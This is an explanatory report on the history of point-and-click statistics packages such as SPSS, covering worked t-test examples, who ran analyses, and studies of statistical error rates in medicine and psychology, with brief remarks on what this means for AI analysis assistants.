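# What point-and-click statistics packages teach about AI tools for non-experts

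## What is a point-and-click statistics package, and which expertise does it replace?

A statistics package is software that runs standard statistical procedures on a user's data. The user chooses a procedure and the columns of data to analyze, and the package does the arithmetic and prints the results. Users of early packages typed commands, but since the 1990s most have used menus and dialogue boxes, hence "point-and-click".

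The best-known package is SPSS, originally the Statistical Package for the Social Sciences. Stauber's anniversary history on IBM's website, *SPSS* (2018), traces it to 1965, when researchers serving the political science department at Stanford University grew tired of using a different program for each analysis. Norman Nie, Tex Hull and Dale Bent had a first version running in 1968. Nie and Hull moved to the University of Chicago the next year, and in 1970 McGraw-Hill published their documentation as the first SPSS manual. *SPSS as an ‘inscription device’*, by Uprichard, Burrows and Byrne, credits the manual with setting off a huge demand for the software. Royalties grew large enough to threaten the university's non-profit status, so in 1975 Nie and Hull made SPSS a company. By then nearly 600 organisations used it. A personal computer version followed in the mid-1980s, but users still had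 to type commands until the Windows version introduced menus in 1992. The other main packages have been BMD (later BMDP), which came out of medical research at the University of California, Los Angeles, along with SAS, Minitab, GENSTAT, GLIM, Stata and, more recently, R, which is really a programming language with statistics built in.

### One comparison, from hand calculation to menus

In an SPSS exercise at the University of Notre Dame, eight men score an average of 30.4 and eight women 26.5. A researcher would usually use a t-test to judge whether the 3.9-point gap could be due to chance in who was sampled. The test divides the gap between the two averages by a measure of how much such gaps vary by chance.

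In the 1920s the researcher could have followed the recipe that the British statistician Fisher (1925), in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, gave for this case. Subtract each score from its group's average, square the results and add them up, which gives 89.9 for the men and 42 for the women. Divide the total by 14, the "degrees of freedom" (sixteen scores, less the two averages already estimated from them). That gives a pooled variance, s², of 9.42. Then

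t = (difference in averages) / √(s² × (1/8 + 1/8)) = 3.875 / 1.53 = 2.53.

The last step is to look up t in a printed table. In the row for 14 degrees of freedom, 2.53 falls between the columns headed .05 and .02, which are p-values. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect and the model's assumptions held. Here it is about .02, so if men and women in general had the same average, a gap at least this wide in either direction would appear in about two samples out of a hundred. Fisher considered .05 a convenient limit, and researchers still commonly call a result below it "significant".

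Someone working this way had to know the formula, why the divisor is 14, which row of the table to read, and when to halve the p-value because only one direction of difference mattered. They also needed patience. *Data Analysis “Back in the Day”* (Cucina and Bowling, 2016) interviewed nine psychologists about their early careers, and some remembered hand-cranked calculators that had no memory or printout. A slip often meant starting again.

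A researcher with access to a computer in the 1960s could write a program in Fortran, a general programming language, or borrow one. Gardner (1969), in *Psychology and the Computer in the Philippines*, catalogued a set of such programs for psychologists there and promised that users needed no programming, only an understanding of the technique. For the two-group t-test they still had to punch the number of variables in columns 1 to 5 of a card, the size of one group in columns 6 to 10 and the size of the other in columns 11 to 15. Out came the averages, the variances and t, but no p-value, so the printed table stayed on the desk. (Ten years later de Jong (1979) could advertise a Fortran program, *TTEST*, that printed the critical values as well.)

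Columns 22 to 27 of Gardner's card held the number that marked a missing score. If the user left them blank, the program treated every zero as missing and left anyone who had actually scored zero out of the analysis. This is an early example of a default, the setting a program uses when the user doesn't choose one.

With SPSS the whole calculation shrank to a line. In the Notre Dame exercise it reads:

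`T-TEST /GROUPS SEX (1,2) /VARIABLES SCORE.`

Commands like this are called syntax. They tell the package what to do and, if the user keeps them, provide a record of what was done. SPSS applied the formula, calculated the degrees of freedom and printed the p-value, but users in the 1970s had to know other things. *Statistical Packages* (Christiansen, 1975), a manual for users at the University of Queensland, describes some of them. The command sat in a deck of punched cards, between other cards that told the local computer whose job this was and how much it might cost. If the user described the data in whole-number format, SPSS was likely to read every value as zero. The procedure ONEWAY, which compares the averages of two or more groups, had a bug that made it ignore any group with the code 0. Examples elsewhere in the manual use 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no", so a user who copied that coding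 and missed the warning would have left everyone who said yes out of the comparison.

Such mistakes took a long time to correct. At the University of Surrey in 1974, students sent their cards over an overnight link to London and collected either results or an error message the next day. One psychologist whom Cucina and Bowling interviewed recalled two-week waits. Personal computers ended these waits while users still had to type commands. The historian Konrad Jarausch, reviewing the new $795 SPSS/PC for the American Historical Association (1985), was delighted that error messages appeared at once, though he had to end each command with a full stop.

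In the Windows version, the user opens a menu, picks the t-test for independent samples, moves "score" into one box and "sex" into another, types the two group codes and clicks OK. The commands still exist behind the boxes, but Field (2018), in a popular SPSS textbook, observes that most beginners ignore the syntax window and are happy to click instead. They no longer need a formula, a table, a column number or a command, but they still need to know which test in the menu fits their data, and the t-test for paired samples is close by in the same list.

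Users also have to interpret the output. SPSS prints the comparison twice, once assuming that both groups vary equally and once without that assumption. The Notre Dame statistics instructor warned students that SPSS used an unfamiliar formula to compute the degrees of freedom for the second version, and admitted not knowing where the formula came from or whether it was correct. A student who had only ever used the menus would have had no reason to notice the formula.

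### Arithmetic expertise and statistical expertise

The clearest account of what the packages left out comes from the statistician David Hand, who was writing in the 1980s about systems meant to supply it. A consulting statistician, according to Hand, in *Expert Systems in Statistics*, talks to clients in order to do four things:

1. refine the research objectives and questions;
2. choose statistical techniques that address them;
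3. apply the techniques;
4. interpret the results.

Hand added that the numbering is misleading, because trying one technique may show that another would be better, and a researcher often refines a question only after somebody has suggested a way to answer it. He estimated that training an expert consultant takes around ten years.

SPSS covers little of this list in the t-test example. A person has to decide to compare average scores, treat the sixteen people as two separate groups, and judge what a gap of 3.9 points means. Even the third task, "apply", is mostly judgement. Hand includes in it questions such as whether the data satisfy the method's assumptions, what to do about outliers and missing values, and how many terms a model should include.

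Regression, the workhorse of much applied research, shows how quickly such questions pile up. A regression describes how the average of one quantity changes with another. In its simplest form it is a straight line,

Y = a + b(x − x̄),

where x̄ is the average of x, a is the average of Y, and b is the change in Y that goes with one more unit of x. In the family data Fisher discussed, each extra inch of a father's height went with about half an inch in the average height of his sons, so b is ½. (A comparison of two groups is a special case: code women 0 and men 1, and b is simply the gap of 3.875.) Fisher stressed that the regression of height on age is a different thing from the regression of age on height. A package will fit either. The user also has to settle which people to leave out, whether the line should bend, and which other variables to add. One complete set of such choices, covering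 variables, exclusions, model and settings, is called a specification, and the same data usually allow a great many.

Hand said that existing software contained arithmetic and algebraic expertise but no statistical expertise. Suppose someone codes the religions of a town's inhabitants as 1 for Anglican, 2 for Catholic and 3 for Muslim, and asks for the sum. The program adds the numbers correctly, but the result is meaningless because the codes are only labels. The packages relied on the user for statistical expertise, by which Hand meant knowing when a technique is appropriate, how to prepare the data for it, and how to draw sensible conclusions afterwards.

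Hand's point holds, though "no statistical expertise" is perhaps a little strong. A default is a sort of statistical judgement, which somebody at the software company made for every user who leaves the setting alone, but they made it without seeing the data or the question.

He also saw the consequences for people he called statistically naive. He meant no insult, since they might be leading researchers in their own discipline. This report calls them non-experts, meaning people who may be expert in their own field but lack the training to judge whether an analysis is right. "Easy use implies easy misuse", he wrote of an SPSS procedure for comparing groups on several outcomes at once. GENSTAT was hard enough to use that only relative experts tried, which accidentally gave it some protection against misuse.

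### Four kinds of error

A tool that prevents one kind of mistake in an analysis may do nothing about another. It helps to sort these mistakes into four kinds, which the sixteen scores can illustrate.

A calculation error is a wrong number from the right method. The women's scores add up to 212, but someone who copies this as 221 gets an average of 27.6 instead of 26.5, and everything calculated from that average is also wrong. Bugs aside, packages are best at preventing this kind of error.

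A reporting error is a mistake in the published account of a sound analysis. For example, the software gives a p-value of .02, but the article prints .002. A careful reader can catch this error without the data, because the p-value must match the reported t statistic and degrees of freedom.

An error in the choice of method is harder to see, and the Notre Dame exercise contains a deliberate one. The men and women in it belong in pairs, so the proper test takes the difference within each pair and checks whether the eight differences average more than zero. They run from −4 to 14, because the higher-scoring men are paired with the lower-scoring women. The average gap is still 3.875, but t falls to 1.84 and the p-value rises from about .02 to about .11, so the result is no longer significant. SPSS runs the wrong test as smoothly as the right one. Ignoring the pairs can also make a significant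 difference appear non-significant. Fisher showed this with a trial in which ten patients had each tried two sleeping drugs. The difference between the drugs was clearly significant when he analysed the figures as pairs, but not when he treated them as coming from two separate sets of patients.

The remaining kind is an error of question or interpretation, in which the researcher runs an analysis that doesn't address what they wanted to know, or misreads the result. The classic case is misreading a p-value, and the mistake appears even in software. In Debian's *t-test.sps*, an example file for the free SPSS-like package PSPP, the programmer's comments define significance as the probability that the two groups have the same average. But the calculation assumes that the averages are the same and measures how surprising the data would then be, so the result cannot also be the probability that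 the assumption is true. A p-value of .02 for the sixteen scores does not mean there is a 2% chance that men and women score the same on average.

SPSS and its rivals took over the arithmetic in Hand's third task and left the rest to the user. An AI assistant, meaning a language model that plans, codes, runs and explains an analysis from a request in ordinary language, can attempt all four tasks, though the user may not be able to check any of them. Someone can upload the sixteen scores, ask whether men do better than women, and receive a more precise question, a choice of test, the p-value and a paragraph on what it means.

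## Who ran statistical analyses before and after the packages?

In British sociology in the early 1970s, a survey analysis required the work of several people. Researchers filled in printed sheets, often from hundreds of questionnaires, and operators punched the contents onto cards. If a card had one mistake, it had to be thrown away and a new one punched. Many British academics, especially the men, could not type and left that to secretaries. Uprichard and colleagues describe this routine in their history of SPSS in the discipline, and they think it limited who could do large quantitative studies. Big surveys took so much labour that only the government ran them.

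SPSS did the arithmetic from the start, but people still had to do most of this work. When the sociologist Sara Arber began teaching SPSS to Surrey undergraduates in 1974, she had them analyse an American survey because she knew of no British one they could use with it. In the early 1980s, Arber, Nigel Gilbert and Angela Dale turned the British government's General Household Survey into documented SPSS files. Students could then analyse a large official survey without collecting or punching any data.

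The sharper break, on this account, came with the personal computer in the mid-1980s. Universities opened PC laboratories, and students moved from classroom discussion to exercises at a screen, where they learned which buttons to click and which parts of the output to read. Earlier courses had spent more time on how researchers construct their data. To calculate an unemployment rate, for instance, someone first has to decide who counts as unemployed, and that choice affects the rate. Some textbooks kept teaching how data are constructed and barely mentioned SPSS. Others, including the 2007 edition of Field's, focused more on the software than on research, and a few tried to teach both.

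Menu layout mattered too. A stem-and-leaf plot shows the actual values as well as their overall shape, but SPSS puts it behind a tick box under descriptive statistics, while it lists the histogram under graphs. Uprichard and colleagues think this makes the stem-and-leaf plot look less useful than it is.

They drew on earlier histories of British sociology, SPSS's corporate website, the recollections of Arber and a few others, and their own careers. Byrne, for example, remembers several failed runs before he worked out that he had been typing exclamation marks instead of the number one. These sources are good evidence of what the work was like, but they don't show how many sociologists ran their own analyses in 1970 or in 1990. The history gives examples of each kind of textbook without counting them, and Byrne himself wrote one of the books it places among those that put understanding first.

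It also doesn't test whether students who learned on menus understood less than students who learned on cards. Uprichard and colleagues say that the card system required a reasonable level of statistical understanding. Perhaps it did, but much of what it required was accurate typing and patience, which a person can have without knowing when to use a t-test.

### How often did a statistician help?

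Douglas Altman, a British medical statistician, complained for years that doctors were doing statistics without enough training or help. In his editorial *The scandal of poor medical research* (1994), he described a serious shortage of statisticians. In *Statistical Reviewing for Medical Journals* (1998), he wrote that people with an inadequate understanding of statistics performed most of the analyses, and that reviewers generally knew no more. He offered this as the main reason for the errors in medical papers, but he didn't count who had run the analyses.

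A few years later he and two colleagues did try to measure how much statistical help authors got. For *How statistical expertise is used in medical research*, published in JAMA, Altman, Goodman and Schroter (2002) gave a short questionnaire to authors as they submitted original research to the BMJ or Annals of Internal Medicine between May and August 2001. According to the plan printed in the Peer Review Congress' *2001 Abstracts* (2001), the questionnaire asked whether anyone with statistical expertise had helped, what that person did and how qualified they were. It also asked whether the authors' institution had such expertise available and, if nobody had helped, why not.

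Authors replied for 704 of 943 papers, and 73% of them reported some methodological input. So among people submitting to these two journals, doctors working alone with a menu-driven package were in the minority. The selective sample helps explain why this seems to conflict with Altman's remark of 1998. The BMJ and Annals are leading general journals, and the many papers that went elsewhere may well have had less help. "Input" could also mean anything from suggesting a sample size to running the whole analysis. There seems to be no similar survey from before the packages, so nobody can say whether 73% was a rise or a fall.

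The survey also found that editors rejected without review 71% of the papers that had no methodological input and 57% of those that had it. This difference of 14 percentage points could have arisen even if a statistician's help had no effect on a paper's chances.

For example, suppose that editors rejected 50% of large trials and 80% of small surveys without review, regardless of who had analysed them. Suppose also that large trials made up 77% of the papers with help but only 30% of those without, because a large trial usually has the money for a statistician. Then the rejection rate would be 0.77 × 50 + 0.23 × 80 = 57% for papers with help and 0.30 × 50 + 0.70 × 80 = 71% for papers without. The whole gap would come from the kind of study. These percentages are invented, but Altman and colleagues planned to separate the papers by study design because of this sort of problem.

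Separating them by design still leaves other differences. Teams with access to a statistician tend to work at richer institutions and may have more experience of writing papers. Authors careful enough to ask for help are probably careful about other things. An editor might also take a statistician's name on the paper as a sign of quality, which would raise the paper's chances of acceptance even if the analysis were no better. To settle the matter, somebody would have to offer a statistician's help to a random half of a group of researchers and compare the results.

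### Which methods and packages appeared in papers?

Counts of the statistical methods in published articles also show what changed. The longest series of such counts covers the New England Journal of Medicine. It began with *Use of Statistical Analysis in The New England Journal of Medicine* (Emerson and Colditz, 1983), which examined 760 research and review articles from 1978 and 1979 to find how many a reader could follow with a given knowledge of statistics. A reader who knew only percentages, averages and standard deviations (a measure of spread) could follow 58% of them. Adding t-tests raised the figure to 67%, and adding contingency tables, which count people by two characteristics at once, raised it to 73%.

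The statistics in the leading journal were not especially difficult at that point. *Research Design and Statistical Procedures* (1986) applied the same approach to family-practice articles, almost half of which contained no statistics. A reader who knew only simple descriptive methods could also follow 58% of these articles, and one who had learned all three steps could follow 76%.

Emerson and Colditz's updated chapter, *Use of Statistical Analysis in the New England Journal of Medicine*, added 115 articles from 1989. Horton and Switzer repeated the survey for 2004 and 2005, and *Statistical Methods in the Journal*, by Sato, Gosho and colleagues (2017), covered all 238 research articles from 2015. The averages below come from a 2017 press release by two of the researchers' universities, Chiba University and the University of Tsukuba, titled *臨床医学研究に生物統計手法は必要不可欠！* (roughly, "Biostatistical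 methods are indispensable to clinical research!"). The shares of articles using two simple kinds of test come from Fagerland's *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* (2012), which compiled them from the earlier surveys.

| New England Journal of Medicine | 1978–79 | 1989 | 2004–05 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of methods per article | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| Articles with t-tests | 44% | 39% | 26% | – |
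| Articles with non-parametric tests | 11% | 21% | 27% | – |

By 2015 only 6% of the articles used no statistics. About 57% used survival analysis, a method for studying the time until an event, such as a relapse, that can include patients who haven't had the event by the end of the study.

The packages must have contributed to this trend, since few people would attempt six methods by hand, but the trend began before SPSS. Altman reports that the share of papers in the journal *Pediatrics* that went beyond descriptive statistics quadrupled between 1952 and 1982, and SPSS did not exist for the first half of that period. The studies also changed. *From Discovery to Verification* (2026) found that randomised trials rose from 17.1% of the New England Journal's articles in 1992 to 25.1% in 2024. The 2015 average also includes sample-size calculations, which appeared in 62% of the articles and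 are more a part of planning a study than of analysing it.

These counts also don't show who did the work. An article with a survival analysis is counted the same way whether it came from a doctor who had found the method in a menu or from a trial team with three statisticians.

The wider range of methods was not always an improvement, either. The non-parametric tests in the table mostly compare the ranks of the scores instead of their averages. Textbooks recommend them for small samples with lopsided data, where the t-test can be unreliable. But their use grew while studies were getting much larger. In September 1972, the typical study had 33 participants in the Lancet and 37 in the BMJ. In September 2007, it had more than 3,000 in both journals.

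Fagerland shows by simulation why this is odd. He repeatedly drew two groups of 1,000 from lopsided populations that had the same average and median but differed by 10% in spread. At the .05 threshold, the t-test gave a false alarm in about 5% of the draws, as expected. The most common rank test came out significant in 99% of the draws from one type of population and 28% from another. It detected a real difference between the groups, but not a difference in averages, which is what most researchers want to compare. Fagerland suspects that authors were following advice meant for small studies (the New England Journal's own instructions recommended these tests without mentioning sample size), and that some preferred the smaller p-value.

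The packages seem to have changed less in dentistry. For *Use of statistical methods in dental research*, Vähänikkilä, Nieminen and colleagues (2009) read 928 articles published in four dental journals in 1996, 2001 and 2006, expecting to find increasing use of advanced methods. Regression became more common, but advanced methods as a whole showed no significant increase, and 37% of the articles used only basic ones. The explanations they suggest include inadequate statistical knowledge and the many dental studies that are small laboratory or animal experiments, which have less need for elaborate adjustments. Advanced methods appeared in 26% of the articles in the most laboratory-focused journal, compared with 72% in the community dentistry journal.

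Counts of the packages named in papers give a slightly better idea of who ran the analyses. Masuadi, Mohamud and colleagues (2021) made the largest count, in *Trends in the Usage of Statistical Software and Their Associated Study Designs*. They searched the medical database PubMed for 14 packages and kept 6,469 articles from three years. SPSS appeared in 27.9% of the articles from 1997, 59.7% of those from 2007 and 51.3% of those from 2017. R had reached 11.4% by 2017. The sample includes only articles that name a package, so these percentages don't cover articles that mention no software.

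Forero and Nieminen (2026), in *Using LLM-generated tools to extract information about reporting statistical software*, examined 1,740 articles from 2021 and 2023. SPSS appeared in 37.1%, R in 14.6% and Stata in 12.5%, while 8.9% named no software. They sampled roughly equal numbers from nine study designs, so these overall figures aren't representative of the literature as a whole. SPSS appeared in 60.8% of the cross-sectional studies, which measure a group of people at a single point in time and are among the easiest for a small team to carry out.

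The pattern differs in fields with more specialists in data analysis. In *Statistical software applications used in health services research*, Dembe, Partridge and Geist (2011) looked at American studies of how health care works, published from 2007 to 2009. Of the 535 that named their software, 46.0% used Stata, 42.6% SAS and only 5.8% SPSS. SAS is harder for beginners than SPSS. All this fits the idea that SPSS was the package of people whose main job wasn't statistics. The evidence is indirect, though, because statisticians use SPSS too and a package's name doesn't show who used it.

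### What users gained

The packages helped people a great deal, most obviously by saving them time. Once researchers no longer had to wait overnight for results, they could run an analysis, notice something strange and try again within a few minutes.

Packages also opened up methods that were hopeless by hand. Uprichard and colleagues mention logistic regression, which became popular in British sociology as computers improved. It deals with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone votes. In its simplest form it is

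ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bx,

where ln is the natural logarithm, p is the probability of a yes, and x is, say, the person's age. In general no formula gives a and b directly. The program starts with a guess, works out a predicted probability for every person in the data, checks how well the predictions fit, adjusts a and b, and goes round again until the numbers settle. With a thousand people and ten variables, each round takes many thousands of sums. Multilevel models, which allow for the fact that pupils in the same school resemble each other, became routine in the same period. Without them, a researcher can easily treat thirty pupils from one class as thirty independent pieces of evidence.

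More complex statistical methods let people ask different questions. *Statistical Analysis in the New England Journal of Medicine*, a letter replying to Emerson and Colditz, warned against teaching doctors only the simple techniques used in most of the journal. If investigators know only simple statistics, it argued, "only simple research questions will be asked".

Whether it was good for non-experts to use these methods themselves depends partly on what they would otherwise have done. Given the shortage of statisticians that Altman described, many doctors had none to consult. Without a package, they would probably have run a simpler analysis or left the data unanalysed. Critics tend instead to compare doctors who use SPSS with doctors who consult a statistician, and the second group will usually do better.

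## Did statistical errors become more common once packages were easy to use?

Many statisticians expected errors to become more common. In the 1970s, some who worked with psychiatrists complained that packages let researchers bypass statisticians who wouldn't simply do as they asked. John Chambers, who designed statistical software, warned in 1981 that cheap computing would bring much "uninformed unguided and simply incorrect analysis", and Hand made a similar complaint about SPSS a few years later. By the end of the 1980s, others worried that courses could teach students to run a package without explaining the statistics behind it.

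SPSS's co-founder was more optimistic at the conference where Chambers gave this warning. In *Statistical Software Design and Scientific Breakthrough*, Nie (1981) argued that fields with weak theory and many overlapping variables had depended on data analysis packages as much as astronomy had on the telescope. Nie had a company to promote, but he and Chambers could both have been right. Chambers predicted a large amount of bad analysis, which is different from predicting that a larger share of analyses would be bad. If packages let ten times as many people analyse data, the result could be many more analyses, both good and bad. Showing that any given analysis became more likely to be wrong would require separate evidence.

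### Medical papers before and after SPSS

That evidence has to come from studies that check a sample of published papers and count how many contain statistical errors. Schor and Karten published the first influential one in medicine in 1966, two years before SPSS first ran. According to Altman, they judged 28% of the papers they reviewed from ten journals statistically acceptable, 68% in need of revision and 5% "unsalvageable". The medical package BMD already existed, but probably few of these authors had used it. So statistical errors were already common in medical papers when running a package still took some effort.

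Ten years later, Gore, Jones and Rytter (1977), in *Misuse of statistical methods*, examined 62 reports with statistical analysis that the BMJ published between January and March 1976. They found errors in 32 of them and fairly serious faults in 18. In five, the summary contained a claim that the data could not support. The error rate was therefore 52%, 29% or 8%, depending on how serious an error must be to count.

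Altman lists thirteen reviews of this kind from 1966 to 1996. The share of acceptable papers ranges from 10% in a 1983 review of four journals to 61% in a 1988 review of 28 papers from one journal. The last review, from 1996, found 30% acceptable, almost the same as Schor and Karten had found thirty years earlier. Altman saw little if any sign that standards were rising. There is no sign that they collapsed either, although the period covers the spread of SPSS, the arrival of the personal computer and the first menus.

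*Methodological review of the level of statistical support declared in radiological research* (Pradhan, Parry and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent study that found at least one statistical error in 147 of 157 radiology articles, or 94%. That is higher than the 1966 figure of 72%, but the difference does not show that errors became more common.

### Why the percentages don't form a trend

The reviewers looked for different things. Strasak, Zaman and colleagues (2007), in *The Use of Statistics in Medical Research*, checked 22 papers from two Austrian medical journals against a list of 46 items. Six of the papers (27%) used a wrong statistical test, and 18 (82%) did not clearly and correctly specify all the tests they used. The share of papers with errors therefore depends heavily on whether poor documentation counts as an error. Some reviews also covered more than statistics. Nasr, Sherif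 and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls in scientific research*, checked every section of 139 articles in an Egyptian cancer journal and found, among other things, that only 25.9% reported the study design.

Reporting standards have also changed, partly because of the packages. Strasak and colleagues marked down 12 of the 22 papers they reviewed for giving a p-value only as a range, such as "less than .05", instead of exactly. In the 1950s, a researcher with a printed table could seldom have given an exact value. Most papers from before computers would fail this checklist because they lack a number that software later made easy to compute.

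Even with an agreed checklist, two statisticians may disagree about a paper. Altman sorted common faults into definite errors, matters of judgement and poor reporting, but admitted he wasn't comfortable with these categories. His definite errors include running an unpaired test on paired data, as in the Notre Dame exercise. But he pointed out that pairs are sometimes only cosmetic. A study might match each sick newborn with the next baby born in the same hospital, and the two babies may have little else in common. Whether it is wrong to ignore such a pairing depends on the study, and a reviewer with many papers to check may not consider this.

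The denominators also vary. McGuigan (1995), in *The use of Statistics in the British Journal of Psychiatry*, found errors in 65 papers from 1993, or 40% of the 164 papers with numerical results. In a comment in the same issue, Hand and Sham (1995) put the figure at 26% by counting all 248 papers the journal had published. Altman's table gives 77 papers for the BMJ review, with 48% acceptable, but the 48% is 30 of the 62 papers that used statistics. For Schor and Karten, the table lists 295 papers, while his text gives 149.

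McGuigan's review is still one of the more useful because it allows a comparison within one journal. In 1979, White had found errors in 45% of 139 papers in the British Journal of Psychiatry. McGuigan found errors in 40% and concluded that there was no evidence of change. But with samples of this size, a five-point difference is compatible with anything from a fall of about 17 points to a rise of about 6. The two reviewers may also have defined errors differently. By the 1990s, more journals were asking statisticians to review papers, which could have hidden some harm from the software.

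A fair test would take papers from the same journals before and after packages spread, remove the dates, and have the same reviewers check them all against one list of errors. That would be slow and expensive, and reviewers who know when each method was fashionable could often guess the dates. For one narrow kind of mistake, however, a computer can check papers from every year by the same rule.

### Recomputing p-values in psychology

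Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, did this with statcheck, a free program that looks for p-values that don't match the numbers printed beside them. They chose psychology because its journals print results in a standard format, which a program can search for. The sixteen scores from the Notre Dame exercise would appear as

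t(14) = 2.53, p = .024,

where 14 is the degrees of freedom.

Suppose the author mistypes the p-value as .002. statcheck converts the article to plain text and picks out every result in the standard format. It then recalculates the p-value from the t of 2.53 and 14 degrees of freedom, gets .024, and flags an inconsistency with the printed .002. The check doesn't show which number is wrong, because the author might equally have mistyped the t. This slip does little harm, since both p-values are below .05. But suppose an author runs the correct, paired test and prints t(7) = 1.84, p = .01. The p-value should be .11, so an effect that isn't significant now looks significant, which Nuijten and colleagues call a gross inconsistency.

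Statcheck makes allowances for rounding and one-sided tests. One of their examples is t(28) = 2.0, p < .05. A t of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of .055, so the result looks like an error. But an author who writes 2.0 may have rounded any number between 1.95 and 2.05, and the p-values for that range run from .0613 down to .0498. Since the reported result could be correct, statcheck accepts it. It also accepts a p-value that would be correct for a one-sided test if the article mentions such a test anywhere.

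"The Prevalence of Statistical Reporting Errors in Psychology (1985–2013)" reports the results of running statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values from the other reported statistics, on 30,717 articles from eight journals. The program found 258,105 results it could read, in 16,695 of the articles. The reported p-value didn't match the recalculated one in 9.7% of these results, and in 1.4% the mismatch changed whether the result was statistically significant. Of the articles with readable results, 49.6% contained at least one mismatch, and 12.9% contained at least one that changed significance.

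These figures are slightly rough. When Nuijten and colleagues compared statcheck with an earlier hand check of 49 articles, the program read only about two-thirds of the results. Most of those it missed were in tables or had an extra figure, such as an effect size, between the test statistic and the p-value. It flagged errors in 7.2% of the results it read, while the human checkers flagged errors in 4.3% of theirs. Much of the gap came from statcheck counting "p = .000" as an error because a p-value can't be exactly zero.

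The trend in errors is easier to trust than the overall rate, because the program applied the same rules throughout. In four of the five journals with a complete run from 1985 to 2013, the average share of inconsistent results in an article fell, and in the fifth it hardly changed. Gross inconsistencies also fell or stayed about the same. SPSS users got menus in 1992, early in this period. If menus had made psychologists more careless in reporting their results, the rate should have gone up.

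By 1985, though, many psychologists had been using packages for years, so the series has no baseline from the days of hand calculation. *The life of p* (Leggett, Thomas and colleagues, 2013) compared articles from 1965 and 2005 in two leading psychology journals. It found more p-values at or just below .05 than expected in both years, with a much larger excess in 2005. Authors in 2005 were also more likely to round down a p-value slightly above .05 or wrongly report it as significant. Leggett and colleagues thought that modern software and greater pressure to publish might explain the change.

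Software could have contributed. A printed table showed a researcher only that a result had missed the .05 level, while a researcher using SPSS could see that it had missed by .002 and might be tempted to get it below .05. But a comparison of two years can't separate the effect of software from the pressure to publish, or from anything else that changed in four decades. Nuijten and colleagues also pointed out that the comparison covered relatively few journals and results, and they saw their own findings as contradicting it. Both could be right if misreporting rose between 1965 and 1985 and then slowly declined, but there are no yearly figures for those two decades to check this.

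Their data do contain a hint of bias. Among results that authors presented as significant, 1.56% were grossly inconsistent, compared with 0.97% of those presented as non-significant. Authors may round p-values down on purpose, or check a welcome result less carefully than a disappointing one. Journals may also prefer to publish papers in which an error happened to make a result significant. All of this can happen without a package, and a package will usually have printed the correct p-value before someone copied it wrongly.

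statcheck has a larger limitation. It catches reporting errors and nothing else. If a student ignores the pairs in the Notre Dame exercise, runs the wrong test and copies out t(14) = 2.53, p = .024 accurately, the program finds no fault. The critics of the packages were mostly worried about mistakes like this one.

### How a lower error rate can mean more errors

Even a reliable downward trend in the error rate wouldn't prove Chambers wrong about the amount of incorrect analysis. That also depends on how many results each paper contains and how many papers there are. If each result has a probability q of being wrong, and errors occur independently, then a paper with n results contains at least one error with probability

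1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose that in some field researchers become a little more careful, so that q falls from 5% to 4%. Meanwhile, software makes it easier to run more tests and write more papers. The numbers here are invented:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with statistics | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Results per paper | 10 | 30 |
| Chance that a result is wrong | 5% | 4% |
| Wrong results | 500 | 3,600 |
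| Papers with at least one error | 40% (about 400) | 71% (about 2,100) |

A randomly chosen result is less likely to be wrong in the later year, but a paper is more likely to contain an error. The field as a whole has about seven times as many wrong results and about nine times as many correct ones (86,400, up from 9,500). The growth in correct results was more or less Nie's point.

Something similar happened in psychology. In the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology and the Journal of Experimental Psychology: General, the average number of readable results per article, among articles that had any, rose from roughly 10–15 in 1985 to about 30 in 2013. The share of inconsistent results in each article fell in both journals, but the share of articles with at least one inconsistency rose. Over the whole period, the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology had one of the lowest rates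 of inconsistency per result of the eight journals, at 9.0%, but the highest share of articles with at least one inconsistency, at 57.6%. That share was high mainly because its articles reported more tests than most, so it doesn't show that their authors were more careless.

(With 23 results per article, about the average in that journal, and a 9% error rate, the formula predicts errors in 89% of articles, far more than the actual 57.6%. Errors evidently cluster, so that some articles have many and others none, and articles also vary a good deal in how many results they contain.)

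Nobody seems to have counted flawed medical papers in the same way. But Altman noted that the number of medical journals was still increasing in 1998, and he saw little evidence that the share of sound papers had improved. If that share didn't improve, the number of flawed papers must have grown along with the literature. The packages can't be the only cause of this growth, since medicine also gained researchers and money.

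### Which errors the packages brought

Statistical errors were common before packages were easy to use, and nobody has shown that they became more common per paper afterwards. The case that packages changed which errors people made is stronger, although its evidence is less systematic than the counts of errors.

Some of the newer mistakes are copied directly from the software's output. Altman told reviewers to be suspicious of p-values of 0.0000 and of equations with asterisks, which computers use as multiplication signs. He had also seen an average length of pregnancy given as 40 weeks and 5.68 days, which is precise to about a quarter of an hour. SPSS shows very small p-values as .000, and many authors copy this into their papers. In the 49 articles that Nuijten and colleagues used to test the program statcheck, 11 of the 56 inconsistencies it found were of this type. These errors are harmless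 in themselves, but they suggest that the author copied a number without thinking about what it meant.

Making tests easy to run also encourages people to run pointless ones. Altman repeats a story about a paper that compared patients before and two years after an intestinal bypass operation. It reported that the patients had become significantly lighter, that their height had not changed significantly, and that they were about two years older, a difference that was also highly significant. Altman doesn't mention what software the researchers used, but it seems unlikely that anyone would have tested the change in age on a hand-cranked calculator.

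A more serious problem is that every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. Among psychology articles with results that statcheck could read, the typical article had 11 such results. If none of the effects behind 11 independent tests were real, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 would be 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. Researchers can guard against this by requiring a smaller p-value when they run many tests, most famously with the Bonferroni correction. Only 96 of the 30,717 articles mentioned that correction by name. Other corrections exist, and some of the tests will have been routine checks that didn't need one, but the figure is still very low.

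Altman thought that researchers' general understanding of simple methods such as the t-test had probably improved. But he warned that the growing use of survival analysis and regression with many variables had brought new problems, many of which "cannot be detected in published papers". A reader can recompute a p-value from a t statistic, but usually can't tell from a printed regression whether the author should have fitted a curve instead of a line, or whether the author added a variable because it improved the p-value. A study that counts errors in published papers will therefore miss many of the mistakes that packages made easier, and it will miss more of them as the typical analysis becomes more complicated.

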